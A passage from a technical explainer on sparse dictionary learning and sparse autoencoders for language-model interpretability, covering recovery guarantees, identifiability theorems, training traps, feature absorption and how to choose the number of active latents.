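Nobody could test every set of 2K atoms in a realistic dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and K = 20, there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Coherence is much easier to calculate because it involves only pairs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, use a standard result that standard algorithms recover the code if

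K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the dictionary's coherence.

The condition comes from comparing the vector's projections onto active and inactive atoms. Suppose K atoms are active and the largest amount is c. The projection onto the atom with that amount is at least c − (K − 1)μc, because each of the other active atoms can reduce it by at most μc. The projection onto an inactive atom is at most Kμc. The largest projection must therefore belong to an active atom if 1 − (K − 1)μ is greater than Kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. An algorithm that repeatedly picks the atom with the largest projection and subtracts its contribution will then never pick an inactive atom.

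For m atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound on coherence is

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

which approaches 1/√d as m grows. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has activation vectors with 2,304 dimensions, so 1/√d is 1/48 and the condition guarantees at most 24 active atoms. The limit is slightly higher for smaller dictionaries, at 26 for 16,384 atoms and 36 for 4,096. Because the limit grows with √d, doubling it takes four times as many dimensions.

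Even these figures assume that the atoms are spread out as evenly as possible. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover only four active atoms.

The guarantee is so weak because it covers the worst case. The most similar pair of atoms alone determines μ, even if all other pairs are perpendicular. Like the bounds for linear probes, the derivation assumes that all interference adds up. The five-atom and six-atom dictionaries above both have a coherence of ½, which guarantees recovery only for K = 1. Yet codes with two atoms are always unique in the five-atom dictionary and sometimes ambiguous in the six-atom one.

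The restricted isometry property avoids this by applying to groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary D has the property for groups of s atoms, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero amounts. In other words, the vector has roughly the same length as its code. If s = 2K and δ is below 1, two different codes with K atoms can't give the same vector, because their difference is a code with at most 2K atoms and its vector can't have length zero. The property also provides stability, which linear independence alone does not. If δ is small, codes that are far apart give vectors that are far apart, so a little noise in the vector can't make a very different code fit equally well.

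Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once d exceeds some constant times K log(M/K), the scaling given earlier for methods that search for the sparsest code. One such method, basis pursuit, considers all the codes that reproduce the vector exactly and selects the one with the smallest sum of the absolute values of its amounts. In the example with five atoms, this sum is 10 at t = 0, 6 at t = 4 and 14 at t = 8, so basis pursuit picks the right code, at t = 4.

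Klindt and colleagues plotted this bound for the vector sizes of several real models, leaving out the constant. For 2,304 dimensions and 100,000 concepts, it allows about 420 active concepts if the constant is 1 and about 62 if the constant is 5, both well above 24. But the atoms in a trained network aren't chosen at random, and testing the isometry property directly would again require examining impossibly many groups. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" and leave the isometry property of transformer activations to future research.

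### Searching for the code

Even when only one sparse code exists, finding it may be hard. There are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 atoms from 4,096. For dictionaries in general, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore rely on the dictionary being well behaved, or accept an approximate answer.

Matching pursuit, the algorithm described above, repeatedly picks the atom with the largest reading and subtracts its contribution. For example, the vector (4, 2, 0, 0) is made of 4 units of the first axis and 2 of the second, and its readings for the five atoms are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 3. Matching pursuit picks the first axis and subtracts 4 units of it, which leaves (0, 2, 0, 0). The new readings are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, so it picks the second axis, which gives the correct code.

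An SAE encoder has only one step. If its weights are the atoms and it keeps the two largest readings, it picks the first axis and d₅, even though d₅'s reading is high only because d₅ overlaps with the two active atoms. Matching pursuit succeeds because it removes the first axis's contribution to d₅'s reading before choosing the next atom.

But matching pursuit also makes errors. For the vector (4, 2, 2, 2), it starts with 5 units of d₅ instead of 4 and needs many further steps to correct this. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the amounts of all the chosen atoms after every step and finds the exact code in two steps.

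Training can improve on an encoder that copies the atoms. Garg and colleagues point out that accurate readings require each atom to be nearly perpendicular to the directions used to read the other concepts, but the atoms need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. However, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that, with more atoms than dimensions, no one-step encoder of this kind can recover every code that uses K atoms. Earlier results in favour of such encoders are compatible with this because they concern typical data and encoders whose weights start close to the true dictionary. An SAE could therefore do well on common combinations of concepts and badly on rare ones.

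*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as amortized inference, meaning that training produces one fast function for all vectors, which replaces a search for the best code for each vector. The resulting codes are less accurate than the best sparse codes, and this loss is called the amortization gap. Klindt and colleagues report that encoders with an extra layer recover codes better and give more interpretable results.

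Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder and compared it with four ordinary designs on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, it reconstructed the images better at every K tested, with about half as many parameters. With K fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms in its dictionary were more similar to one another than those in the other dictionaries, but the atoms it used together for any one image were less similar. Early steps tended to select shapes like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

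This supports the view that one-step encoders have trouble with similar atoms, at least for small images. It doesn't settle which encoder is better for studying a language model. Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful search might find structure that the network can't use.

### When nobody knows the dictionary

Researchers studying a real network have to find both the atoms and the codes, which would be impossible without sparsity, even with unlimited data. Let the columns of a matrix X be the activation vectors, those of D the atoms and those of Z the codes, so that X = DZ. For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR and the codes R⁻¹Z give the same X. In a plane, for example, any two non-parallel directions can describe every vector.

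Sparsity removes most of this freedom, because the codes R⁻¹Z usually have many more nonzero entries than Z. The remaining freedom to reorder the atoms, or to double an atom's length and halve its amounts, is harmless.

The simplest case is K = 1, where every activation vector lies on one of M lines through the origin and each line is the direction of one atom. Hillar and Sommer show that M vectors, one from each line, are enough to determine the dictionary, as long as any alternative dictionary also has M atoms and uses only one per vector.

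With K = 2, each vector lies in the plane spanned by its two atoms. The plane for "tennis" and "final" meets the plane for "tennis" and "England" in a line, and the atom for "tennis" lies along that line. One plane alone isn't enough to identify its atoms, because other pairs of directions span the same plane.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a general uniqueness theorem in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer summarize it, the theorem requires at least K + 1 vectors for every set of K atoms. The amounts must vary enough that the vectors from each set span K dimensions and vectors from different sets don't align by accident. Any alternative dictionary and its codes must meet the same requirements, and both dictionaries must satisfy the spark condition.

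Hillar and Sommer dropped all requirements on the rival dictionary except that it has M atoms and uses at most K of them per vector. Any method that reproduces the data perfectly within those limits has therefore found the true dictionary. Their main theorem uses K × C(M, K)² vectors, where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K atoms from M. If the amounts of each atom are random, (K + 1) × C(M, K) vectors are enough with probability one.

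For five atoms and K = 2, these formulas give 200 and 30 vectors. For 4,096 atoms and K = 20, even the smaller number is about 10⁵⁵, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors. The formulas give sufficient numbers, but far fewer vectors may be enough. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed that some or all of the atoms remain recoverable when the number of different combinations in the data grows only polynomially. Their results also allow for noise, an overestimate of the dictionary's size and some violations of the spark condition.

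### How much data any method needs

There is also a lower limit on the amount of data, which no algorithm can avoid however much computing power it uses. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, considered noisy vectors in which every set of K atoms is equally likely and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property. They measured the squared distance between each learned atom and the true one, and added these errors over all M atoms. Given enough data, the worst-case error of the best possible method is at least proportional to

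M²/(N × SNR)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. Anything in the activations that isn't a sparse sum of atoms counts as noise.

To keep the total error fixed, N therefore has to grow with M², so doubling the number of atoms takes four times as many vectors. This means the number of recoverable atoms grows with the square root of the number of vectors. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the DB-KSVD paper mistakenly gives this as the square. The post makes the same mistake about K, whose limit under the coherence guarantee grows with the square root of d.

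The M² arises partly because Jung and colleagues added the errors of all the atoms. The bound on the average error per atom is proportional to M/(N × SNR), so if only the average matters, the bound requires N to grow in proportion to M. The constant is also small. For 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, 2.6 million vectors and an SNR of 1, the bound on the total squared error is only about 0.004, which doesn't rule out very accurate recovery. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for calculating how many vectors to collect.

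Still, the scaling isn't just an artefact of the proof, because Jung and colleagues found a simple method whose error has nearly the same form as the bound. Their result holds for dictionaries close to the coordinate axes, with all nonzero amounts equal to 1 or −1 and little noise.

The data must also contain every atom at least once. If all atoms are equally common, this takes on the order of (M/K) log M vectors. With a constant of 1, that is about 58,000 vectors for M = 100,000 atoms and K = 20. Real concepts vary widely in frequency, so the rare ones determine how much data is needed. A concept that occurs in one vector in 10 million would appear only about 800 times in 8 billion vectors.

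### Rival dictionaries of other sizes

The classical theorems compare the true dictionary with others of the same size and the same K, but researchers know neither number. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues allows some alternatives to differ in both. It assumes that the true dictionary describes each vector exactly, using positive amounts of at most K of its M atoms. An alternative dictionary must do the same with at most k of its m atoms. All atoms have length 1.

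Both dictionaries must satisfy the lower half of the isometry property. For the rival dictionary B, this means that

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The true dictionary satisfies the same condition with 2K in place of 2k.

The last condition, K-richness, concerns the inputs. The codes that use only a given set of K true atoms lie in a K-dimensional space. For every such set, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces may contain all the codes that occur. For K = 2, for example, the pairs of amounts for "tennis" and "final" must not all lie on a finite number of lines.

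Under these conditions, a rival with M atoms and k = K must be the true dictionary, apart from the order of its atoms. The theorem also includes the two earlier results, that k can't be below K and that it must be at least 2K if the rival has fewer than M atoms. Peng and colleagues first proved more restricted versions of the paper's theorems. AI systems then proved the final versions, which the proof checker Lean verified.

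The proof has three steps.

1. Choose any K true atoms. The rival has only finitely many sets of k atoms with which to describe the vectors that those K atoms produce. By richness, one of these sets must describe the whole K-dimensional space they span. Fewer than K atoms can't span K dimensions, so k is at least K.
2. If k = K and m = M, each set of K true atoms spans exactly the same space as some set of K rival atoms. Now take two sets of true atoms with only one atom in common. Their spaces meet in that atom's line, as the two tennis planes do. The matching rival spaces must meet in the same line, so one of the rival's atoms lies on it. Both atoms have length 1 and positive amounts, so they are identical.
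3. If k is less than 2K, link every true atom to the rival atoms that are needed to describe it. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so it has links to at least as many rival atoms as it has members. By the first step, any group of up to K true atoms has links to at most k rival atoms, which is fewer than 2K. A new lemma shows that these two facts make it possible to pair every true atom with a different rival atom. The rival must therefore have at least M atoms.

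The second step also applies to rival dictionaries with more than M atoms if they use at most K at a time. Such a dictionary must contain all the true atoms, and its extra atoms are never active. This is encouraging for researchers who choose a large m because they don't know M. But the theorem doesn't rule out rivals with M or more atoms that can use more than K at once, so it offers no guarantee if someone sets K too high.

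Peng and colleagues also proved a result for almost every choice of M atoms in d dimensions. A rival with M′ atoms, where M′ is greater than d, must use at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

of them for some vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, a rival with 1% fewer atoms than the true dictionary needs at least 42 at a time, and one with 10% fewer needs at least 411. If the true K is 20, leaving out even a small fraction of the atoms is therefore very costly for a dictionary that has to be exact.

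### How realistic the conditions are

When K is at least 2, richness can't hold exactly for any finite set of inputs. Each code lies on a line through the origin, so finitely many codes lie on finitely many lines, which richness forbids. Richness fails even for the set of all possible inputs to a real language model, since a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts.

In principle, a large finite dataset can do the same job. The first step of the proof only needs K linearly independent vectors from the same set of true atoms to share one set of rival atoms. With enough vectors for each set of true atoms, some of them must share a set of rival atoms, because there are only finitely many such sets. Hillar and Sommer obtained their sample sizes this way, which is why the numbers are so large.

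On a finite dataset, a dictionary with one atom per data point is a competing solution, because it can satisfy the isometry condition as long as no two vectors are nearly parallel. As the dataset grows, it will inevitably contain nearly parallel vectors, and the condition then rules out this dictionary. In thousands of dimensions, however, that could take an enormous number of vectors.

Richness also requires every combination of K concepts to occur, including combinations that make no sense. For example, a text's only sporting result can't be both a decisive victory and a draw. But to identify one atom, the second step of the proof needs just two sets of K concepts that share only that atom's concept, each set occurring with sufficiently varied amounts of its concepts. Real data might meet this weaker requirement for many concepts.

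They can't meet it for concepts that always occur together, or where one concept implies another. Suppose every text about Wimbledon is also about tennis. A vector with 3 units of "tennis" and 2 of "Wimbledon" can be rewritten as

3 × tennis + 2 × Wimbledon = 5 × tennis + 2 × (Wimbledon − tennis)

so a dictionary that replaces the direction for "Wimbledon" with the difference between the two directions (rescaled to length 1) is just as exact and just as sparse. Only a text about Wimbledon but not tennis could distinguish between them. Peng and colleagues point out that the corresponding atoms are still active on the same inputs. Someone who labels atoms by looking at those inputs would therefore give both versions the same label, but changing a model's activations along the two directions could have different effects.

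The isometry condition excludes duplicate atoms. Without it, a rival decomposition could have two copies of the atom for "tennis", one for men's matches and the other for women's, and still reproduce every vector. The condition requires the cosine between any two atoms to be at most 1 − γ², which is 0.75 when γ = 0.5.

The true dictionary must also meet this condition, which may be unrealistic if related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" have very similar directions. A smaller γ would allow more similar directions but make the codes less stable, since an error in the vector can produce an error up to 1/γ times as large in the code. With γ = 0.1, the cosine between two directions can be as high as 0.99, but the error in the code can be up to ten times the error in the vector.

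The argument so far assumes an exact description, which no SAE achieves on real activations. The recovery principle, also from Peng and colleagues, extends the argument to dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct.

### What training actually finds

A uniqueness theorem identifies the best dictionary but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two concepts that never occur together, represented by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The error is zero when each concept has its own latent.

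Training can instead get stuck with one latent that responds to both concepts and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other is never active. The squared error is ½ for each concept, or 1 in total. No adjustment to the active latent can reduce this total, because a single direction can't reconstruct two perpendicular ones. The inactive latent receives no gradient, so training can't change it.

The paper proves that such traps are common. It considers data so sparse that concepts mostly occur one at a time, and divides the concepts into groups, each with one latent that responds to every concept in the group. If an encoder can produce this pattern and at least one group has several concepts, there is a solution with positive error that training can't improve by adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder while the pattern stays the same. At this solution, the SAE has polysemantic latents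 even though the data have a perfect monosemantic description.

The paper also shows that an SAE can have almost no reconstruction error without recovering any of the true concepts. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because they apply only when each vector uses at most K atoms, while the paper's condition for zero error doesn't limit how many latents can jointly represent one concept. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right atoms unless its codes are also sparse enough.

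To see how often training succeeds, the same paper tested SAEs on artificial data that satisfy the linear model exactly. The data had 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, each absent at least 99% of the time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. A concept counted as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had an absolute cosine above 0.95 with the concept's true direction. Even on these data, which are much simpler than language, SAEs with a top-K rule recovered only 84.9% of the concepts. Those with ReLU and an L1 penalty recovered none, and their average best cosine was 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. A result that close to chance may be due more to the training settings than to the L1 penalty itself.

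One way to escape the traps is to reset inactive latents, as Bricken and colleagues did. In the paper's test on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, an SAE with 131,072 latents reached a lower final error with resetting than without. Another way is to fix some latents to known concept directions. On the artificial data, this raised the top-K SAEs' recovery of the remaining concepts from 84.9% to 87.6%.

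Nobody knows the true atoms of real activations, but researchers can still check whether a completely different algorithm does better. Valentin and colleagues tried DB-KSVD, a faster version of a classic algorithm called KSVD. KSVD alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a code for each vector by matching pursuit. It then updates each atom by taking the vectors that use it, subtracting the contributions of all the other atoms and finding the direction that best fits what remains. DB-KSVD processes data and atoms in batches, which reduced the time for one run on 2.6 million vectors from an estimated 30 days or more to about 8 minutes.

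They applied DB-KSVD to Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms and K values of 20, 40 and 80. They compared it with SAEs on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard benchmark. The metrics include how well the language model works when reconstructed activations replace the originals, how well a few atoms predict labelled concepts, and how well a language model can describe what each atom responds to. On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD was broadly competitive with SAE designs on five of the metrics, but its atoms were harder to describe. The results were similar for the larger dictionary and for Pythia-160M.

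Valentin and colleagues take this as evidence that SAEs find good solutions and that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. Matching pursuit searches more thoroughly than the one-step encoder but gained little, which suggests that the one-step encoder isn't a serious handicap on these metrics. But two dictionaries can score similarly without containing the same atoms, and both methods could be missing the same concepts.

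The DB-KSVD dictionaries also contained a noticeable number of near-duplicate atoms, which the isometry condition rules out. A variant that learns the atoms in successive groups, fitting each group to what the previous ones left unexplained, had far fewer. Its atoms were easier to describe and better at separating related concepts, although it did slightly worse on two other metrics. Valentin and colleagues suspect that the near-duplicates explain the low interpretability scores, but they could not tell whether the improvement came from better atoms or from more accurate codes.

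## Whether concepts are really used sparsely

The recovery theorems apply only to activation vectors that are sums of a few atoms. Researchers often justify this assumption by calling concepts "sparse", but the word can stand for three different claims:

- Concepts are rare in the world, so most texts and pictures lack most of the properties that a person could name.
- A network activates only a few concepts at once.
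- The sparsest code for an activation vector is the true one, in that it contains the concepts the network uses, in the amounts it uses.

Most concepts are clearly rare, and there is indirect evidence that networks activate few of them at once. But an SAE also relies on the sparsest code being the true one, which can be false even when every concept is rare and has its own direction.

### Evidence that few concepts are active

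Specific concepts are plausibly rare. Few texts mention Novak Djokovic, for example. Image statistics also provide evidence of sparse use. When an edge detector scans a photograph, most of its readings are close to zero and a few are very large, because most small patches have no edge at the right position and angle. The edge-like patterns that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs are consistent with this. But such readings are weak evidence that edges are the true atoms, because contrast varies so much across a photograph that even random filters produce them if their weights add up to zero.

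Bricken and colleagues link the rarity of concepts in the data to their sparse use in the network. They cite the toy models of superposition, which stored extra features only when those features were usually absent. If a layer of a real model holds many more concepts than dimensions, most of those concepts must therefore be inactive most of the time, or interference would make them unreadable.

Published SAEs have few active latents. According to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the number of active latents is on average 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the dictionary size, and similar inputs largely share the same active latents. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 3 27B had about 45 active latents per prompt, and only 132 to 152 different latents were active on at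 least one of the 1,600 prompts about summaries.

These counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because the people who train an SAE choose roughly how many latents it activates. The Gemma SAE had a nominal L0 of 60, so it would activate about 60 latents even if the network were using thousands of concepts. The count means little without a measure of what the reconstruction leaves out.

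Active latents also may not correspond to concepts. In the experiments in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), an average of 75% of the active SAE latents were not directly interpretable from the context.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Some properties are common. Every token has a position in its sentence, for example, and a model needs to track it to predict where the sentence ends. SAEs regularly learn dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers have wondered whether these are a side effect of training.

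In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for both dictionary sizes they tried. This suggests that dense latents do reflect something in the activations.

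Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE can't use a latent in a negative amount, so it needs two latents to cover both halves of a line. Such a pair could represent a single quantity that is almost always present and can be positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues worked out what some of these latents do:

- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
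- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- Some affect how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens.
- In the final layer, some raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

The letter latents make up 21 of the about 105 dense latents in that layer, or 20%. Each dense latent is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together the dense latents add more than ten to the average K.

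Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair of them distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one member of such a pair, then asked a second language model which member's examples the resulting text matched. For the pairs that responded most reliably, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. These directions might mark whichever topic is current, which would conflict with the premise that each direction has one fixed meaning. They might also stand for an abstract property that is hard to describe.

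Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Even where a dense subspace is real, the directions learned within it may be wrong. Sparsity normally rules out alternative sets of directions because they would need more active atoms. But if several concepts are almost always active, many sets of directions describe them about equally well.

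### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even if every concept a network used were a direction, the sparsest code might leave out some of those concepts. Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical example of this, in which a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The 50 axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a different mixture of them.

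Different circuits (groups of connected operations in the network) read different directions in this subspace. Some read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read "furriness" to infer that someone with allergies may have a problem, or "size", which also applies to houses. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as concepts, and a circuit can read any of them by projecting onto that concept's direction.

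The activation vector for an elephant has two exact descriptions:

x = 1 × elephant

x = a₁ × size + a₂ × furriness + … + a₅₀ × tail length

Suppose all the directions have length 1, the attributes are perpendicular and an elephant has equal amounts of all 50. Each amount is then 1/√50, or about 0.14, so the penalty for using the attributes is their sum, about 7.1. The penalty for using the single "elephant" atom is 1, so an SAE with enough latents would learn the animals. Its code would then have no entry for size, and a circuit that reads size would appear to connect to all 1,000 animals. A dictionary of attributes would make that circuit simple, but every lookup of an animal fact would then combine 50 inputs.

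Even with all 1,050 atoms in the dictionary, no encoder can produce a code that both contains the amounts the circuits read and adds up to the activation vector x. The circuits read 1 for "elephant" and 0.14 for each of the 50 attributes, and the atoms weighted by these amounts add up to 2x. Halving the amounts gives x but makes them wrong, so the lookup circuit for elephants appears to get half its input from the "elephant" atom and half from the attributes.

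Critics replied that this model has no separate concept of an elephant, only attributes that often occur together. They argued that because the model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes, the attributes are the basic units and a dictionary should contain only those. The counterargument was that the "elephant" direction still has its own circuits, and describing them in terms of 50 attributes would obscure them for the same reason that describing them in terms of neurons does.

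Another objection was that further training could leave a model with two patterns for the same concept. If the model later learned which animals' names score well in Scrabble, new circuits might respond to an elephant's attributes plus a high score, while older circuits still responded to the original attributes. A tool that labelled both patterns "elephant" would hide the difference. Defenders of the example answered that an ordinary "elephant" direction can also shift during training, and that a good tool should report two related directions in either case.

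One could give each animal in the example a label in extra dimensions, separate from its attributes. A dictionary of labels and attributes would then be exact, but it would need up to 51 atoms to represent an ordinary elephant. A single "elephant" atom that combined the label and attributes would still have a lower penalty. Such combined atoms would have less of an advantage if the data contained many tiny elephants and pink rabbits, because each new combination would need another atom.

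Some participants suggested using whichever description is shortest for each input, such as "rabbit" for an ordinary rabbit and "rabbit" plus a little "cute" for an especially cute one. Another proposal was to start with the network's weights, identify its circuits and see which directions they read. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues more generally that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations instead of the features the model computes with. The animal example is a thought experiment, though, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real networks.

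### Composite atoms

A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong atoms when the right ones are known. As with the red circle, using one atom for two perpendicular concepts that occur together lowers the sum of the amounts from 2 to 1.41. This reduction can be large enough that an SAE learns the combined atom and leaves out a real concept.

Suppose an SAE has three latents and the data have three perpendicular concepts, "tennis", "final" and "chess", each with an amount of 1 when present. "Tennis" and "final" are often present separately and occur together in 5% of inputs. "Chess" occurs alone in 0.5% of inputs. With λ = 0.2, and ignoring shrinkage, the third latent has two possible uses:

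- A latent for "tennis final" lowers the average score by 0.05 × 0.2 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.006.
- A latent for "chess" removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.2, so it lowers the average score by 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.004.

Training therefore favours the composite latent, and the dictionary has no atom for chess. A one-step encoder can produce this code. If t and f are the readings for "tennis" and "final", then ReLU(t − f), ReLU(f − t) and ReLU(t + f − 1) respond respectively to tennis alone, a final alone and both together.

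With λ below about 0.15, the chess latent would be the better choice, but lowering λ also makes codes less sparse in general. A fourth latent could represent chess, but any further latents might represent tennis finals with different proportions of the two concepts. So a large dictionary might still contain many combinations and miss some rare concepts.

One proposed remedy for composite atoms is to penalize similarity between atoms, since a composite is similar to each of its parts. In a quick trial on a one-layer language model, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, but this result does not show that the penalty removes composites. It would also penalize true concepts with similar directions, and it could miss some composites because three of them can be perpendicular to one another.

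Researchers can look for this kind of failure in a task whose relevant concepts they already know. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The relevant concepts are the two names and the order in which they first appear. Dictionaries built from labels for these concepts approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model's answers.

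SAEs found interpretable latents for the same task but gave less control. They tended to split two-valued concepts into many latents without a clear meaning. When two concepts mattered, the SAEs also tended to learn only the one present in larger amounts, even if the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both problems in toy models, which suggests that the problems aren't specific to this task.

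### Feature absorption

A different problem arises when one concept implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so an SAE that represents both facts separately needs two active latents for it. The SAE needs only one if the latent for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S" and the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

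Let g be the direction of the general concept and s that of the specific one, with g and s perpendicular and of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much absorption there is. The encoder reads the general concept along g − δs and the specific one along s, and the decoder's atoms are g and s + δg. A token that has only the general concept activates the general latent with an amount of 1, as it should. When both concepts are present, the amounts are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

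(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s.

This is exact for every δ, but the sum of the amounts is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive. The atom s + δg is longer than 1, which SAEs usually don't allow, but rescaling it to length 1 changes the sum to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Unlike the composite in the previous example, absorption doesn't require a spare latent or the loss of another concept.

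Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When a specific concept could occur only with a more general one, absorption appeared. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present.

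They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", while another latent responded to variants of that word. The "short" latent's atom had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction. But its amount was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent does when active.

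To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, which strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Setting it to zero had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom, so the model had been getting the first letter from the "short" latent.

Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single specific latent clearly dominates.

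This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Someone who looks at the inputs that activate the general latent will see only words that start with S and may conclude that it detects every such word. Similarly, a latent for deception could be inactive on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Setting K too low or too high

Absorption might suggest that researchers should simply allow more active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied how this choice affects the atoms an SAE learns. They created toy data from 50 perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, with correlated concepts and an average of 11 active at once, and trained SAEs with K set to 5, 11 and 18. (K here is an average over inputs.)

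With K = 11, the SAE learned the true directions. With K = 18, many latents were correct but others mixed several concepts. With K = 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for the most common concepts were worst.

An SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by mixing concepts that often occur together. Suppose it can use only one latent for inputs that always contain A and contain B 80% of the time, each in an amount of 1. Reconstructing A alone leaves an average squared error of 0.8. Reconstructing A + 0.8B leaves an error of 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it isn't, for an average of 0.16. The learned direction is therefore a mixture of A and B, even though A is itself a good direction.

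Concepts that rarely occur together have the opposite effect. Each concept's atom includes the other's direction with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Because most pairs of topics rarely appear in the same text, this could add a lot of noise to a real dictionary.

Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but this comparison can't detect the problem and would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. At K = 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true atoms had an error of 4.88.

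Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different test, which measures how strongly activation vectors project onto atoms that should be irrelevant. Most concepts are absent from any one input, so most projections should be close to zero. If the atoms are mixtures of concepts, many of them overlap with something in the input, and their projections are larger. The test sorts all the projections for a batch of inputs from largest to smallest, and the score is the value at a point well past those that the active atoms could account for. For language models, a point near the middle of the list worked best. Researchers train SAEs with different values of K and look for the K with the lowest score. In the toy data, this was the true value of 11.

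They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the score rose sharply when K fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties at roughly this K, in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the estimate was 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

If that estimate is right, the mathematical guarantees are less reassuring. Coherence guarantees recovery of at most about 25 active atoms in Gemma-2-2B, and a K of 200 is about eight times that. For random dictionaries with 100,000 concepts, the rough limit is 62 or 420 depending on the value assumed for an unknown constant, so 200 could be above or below the limit.

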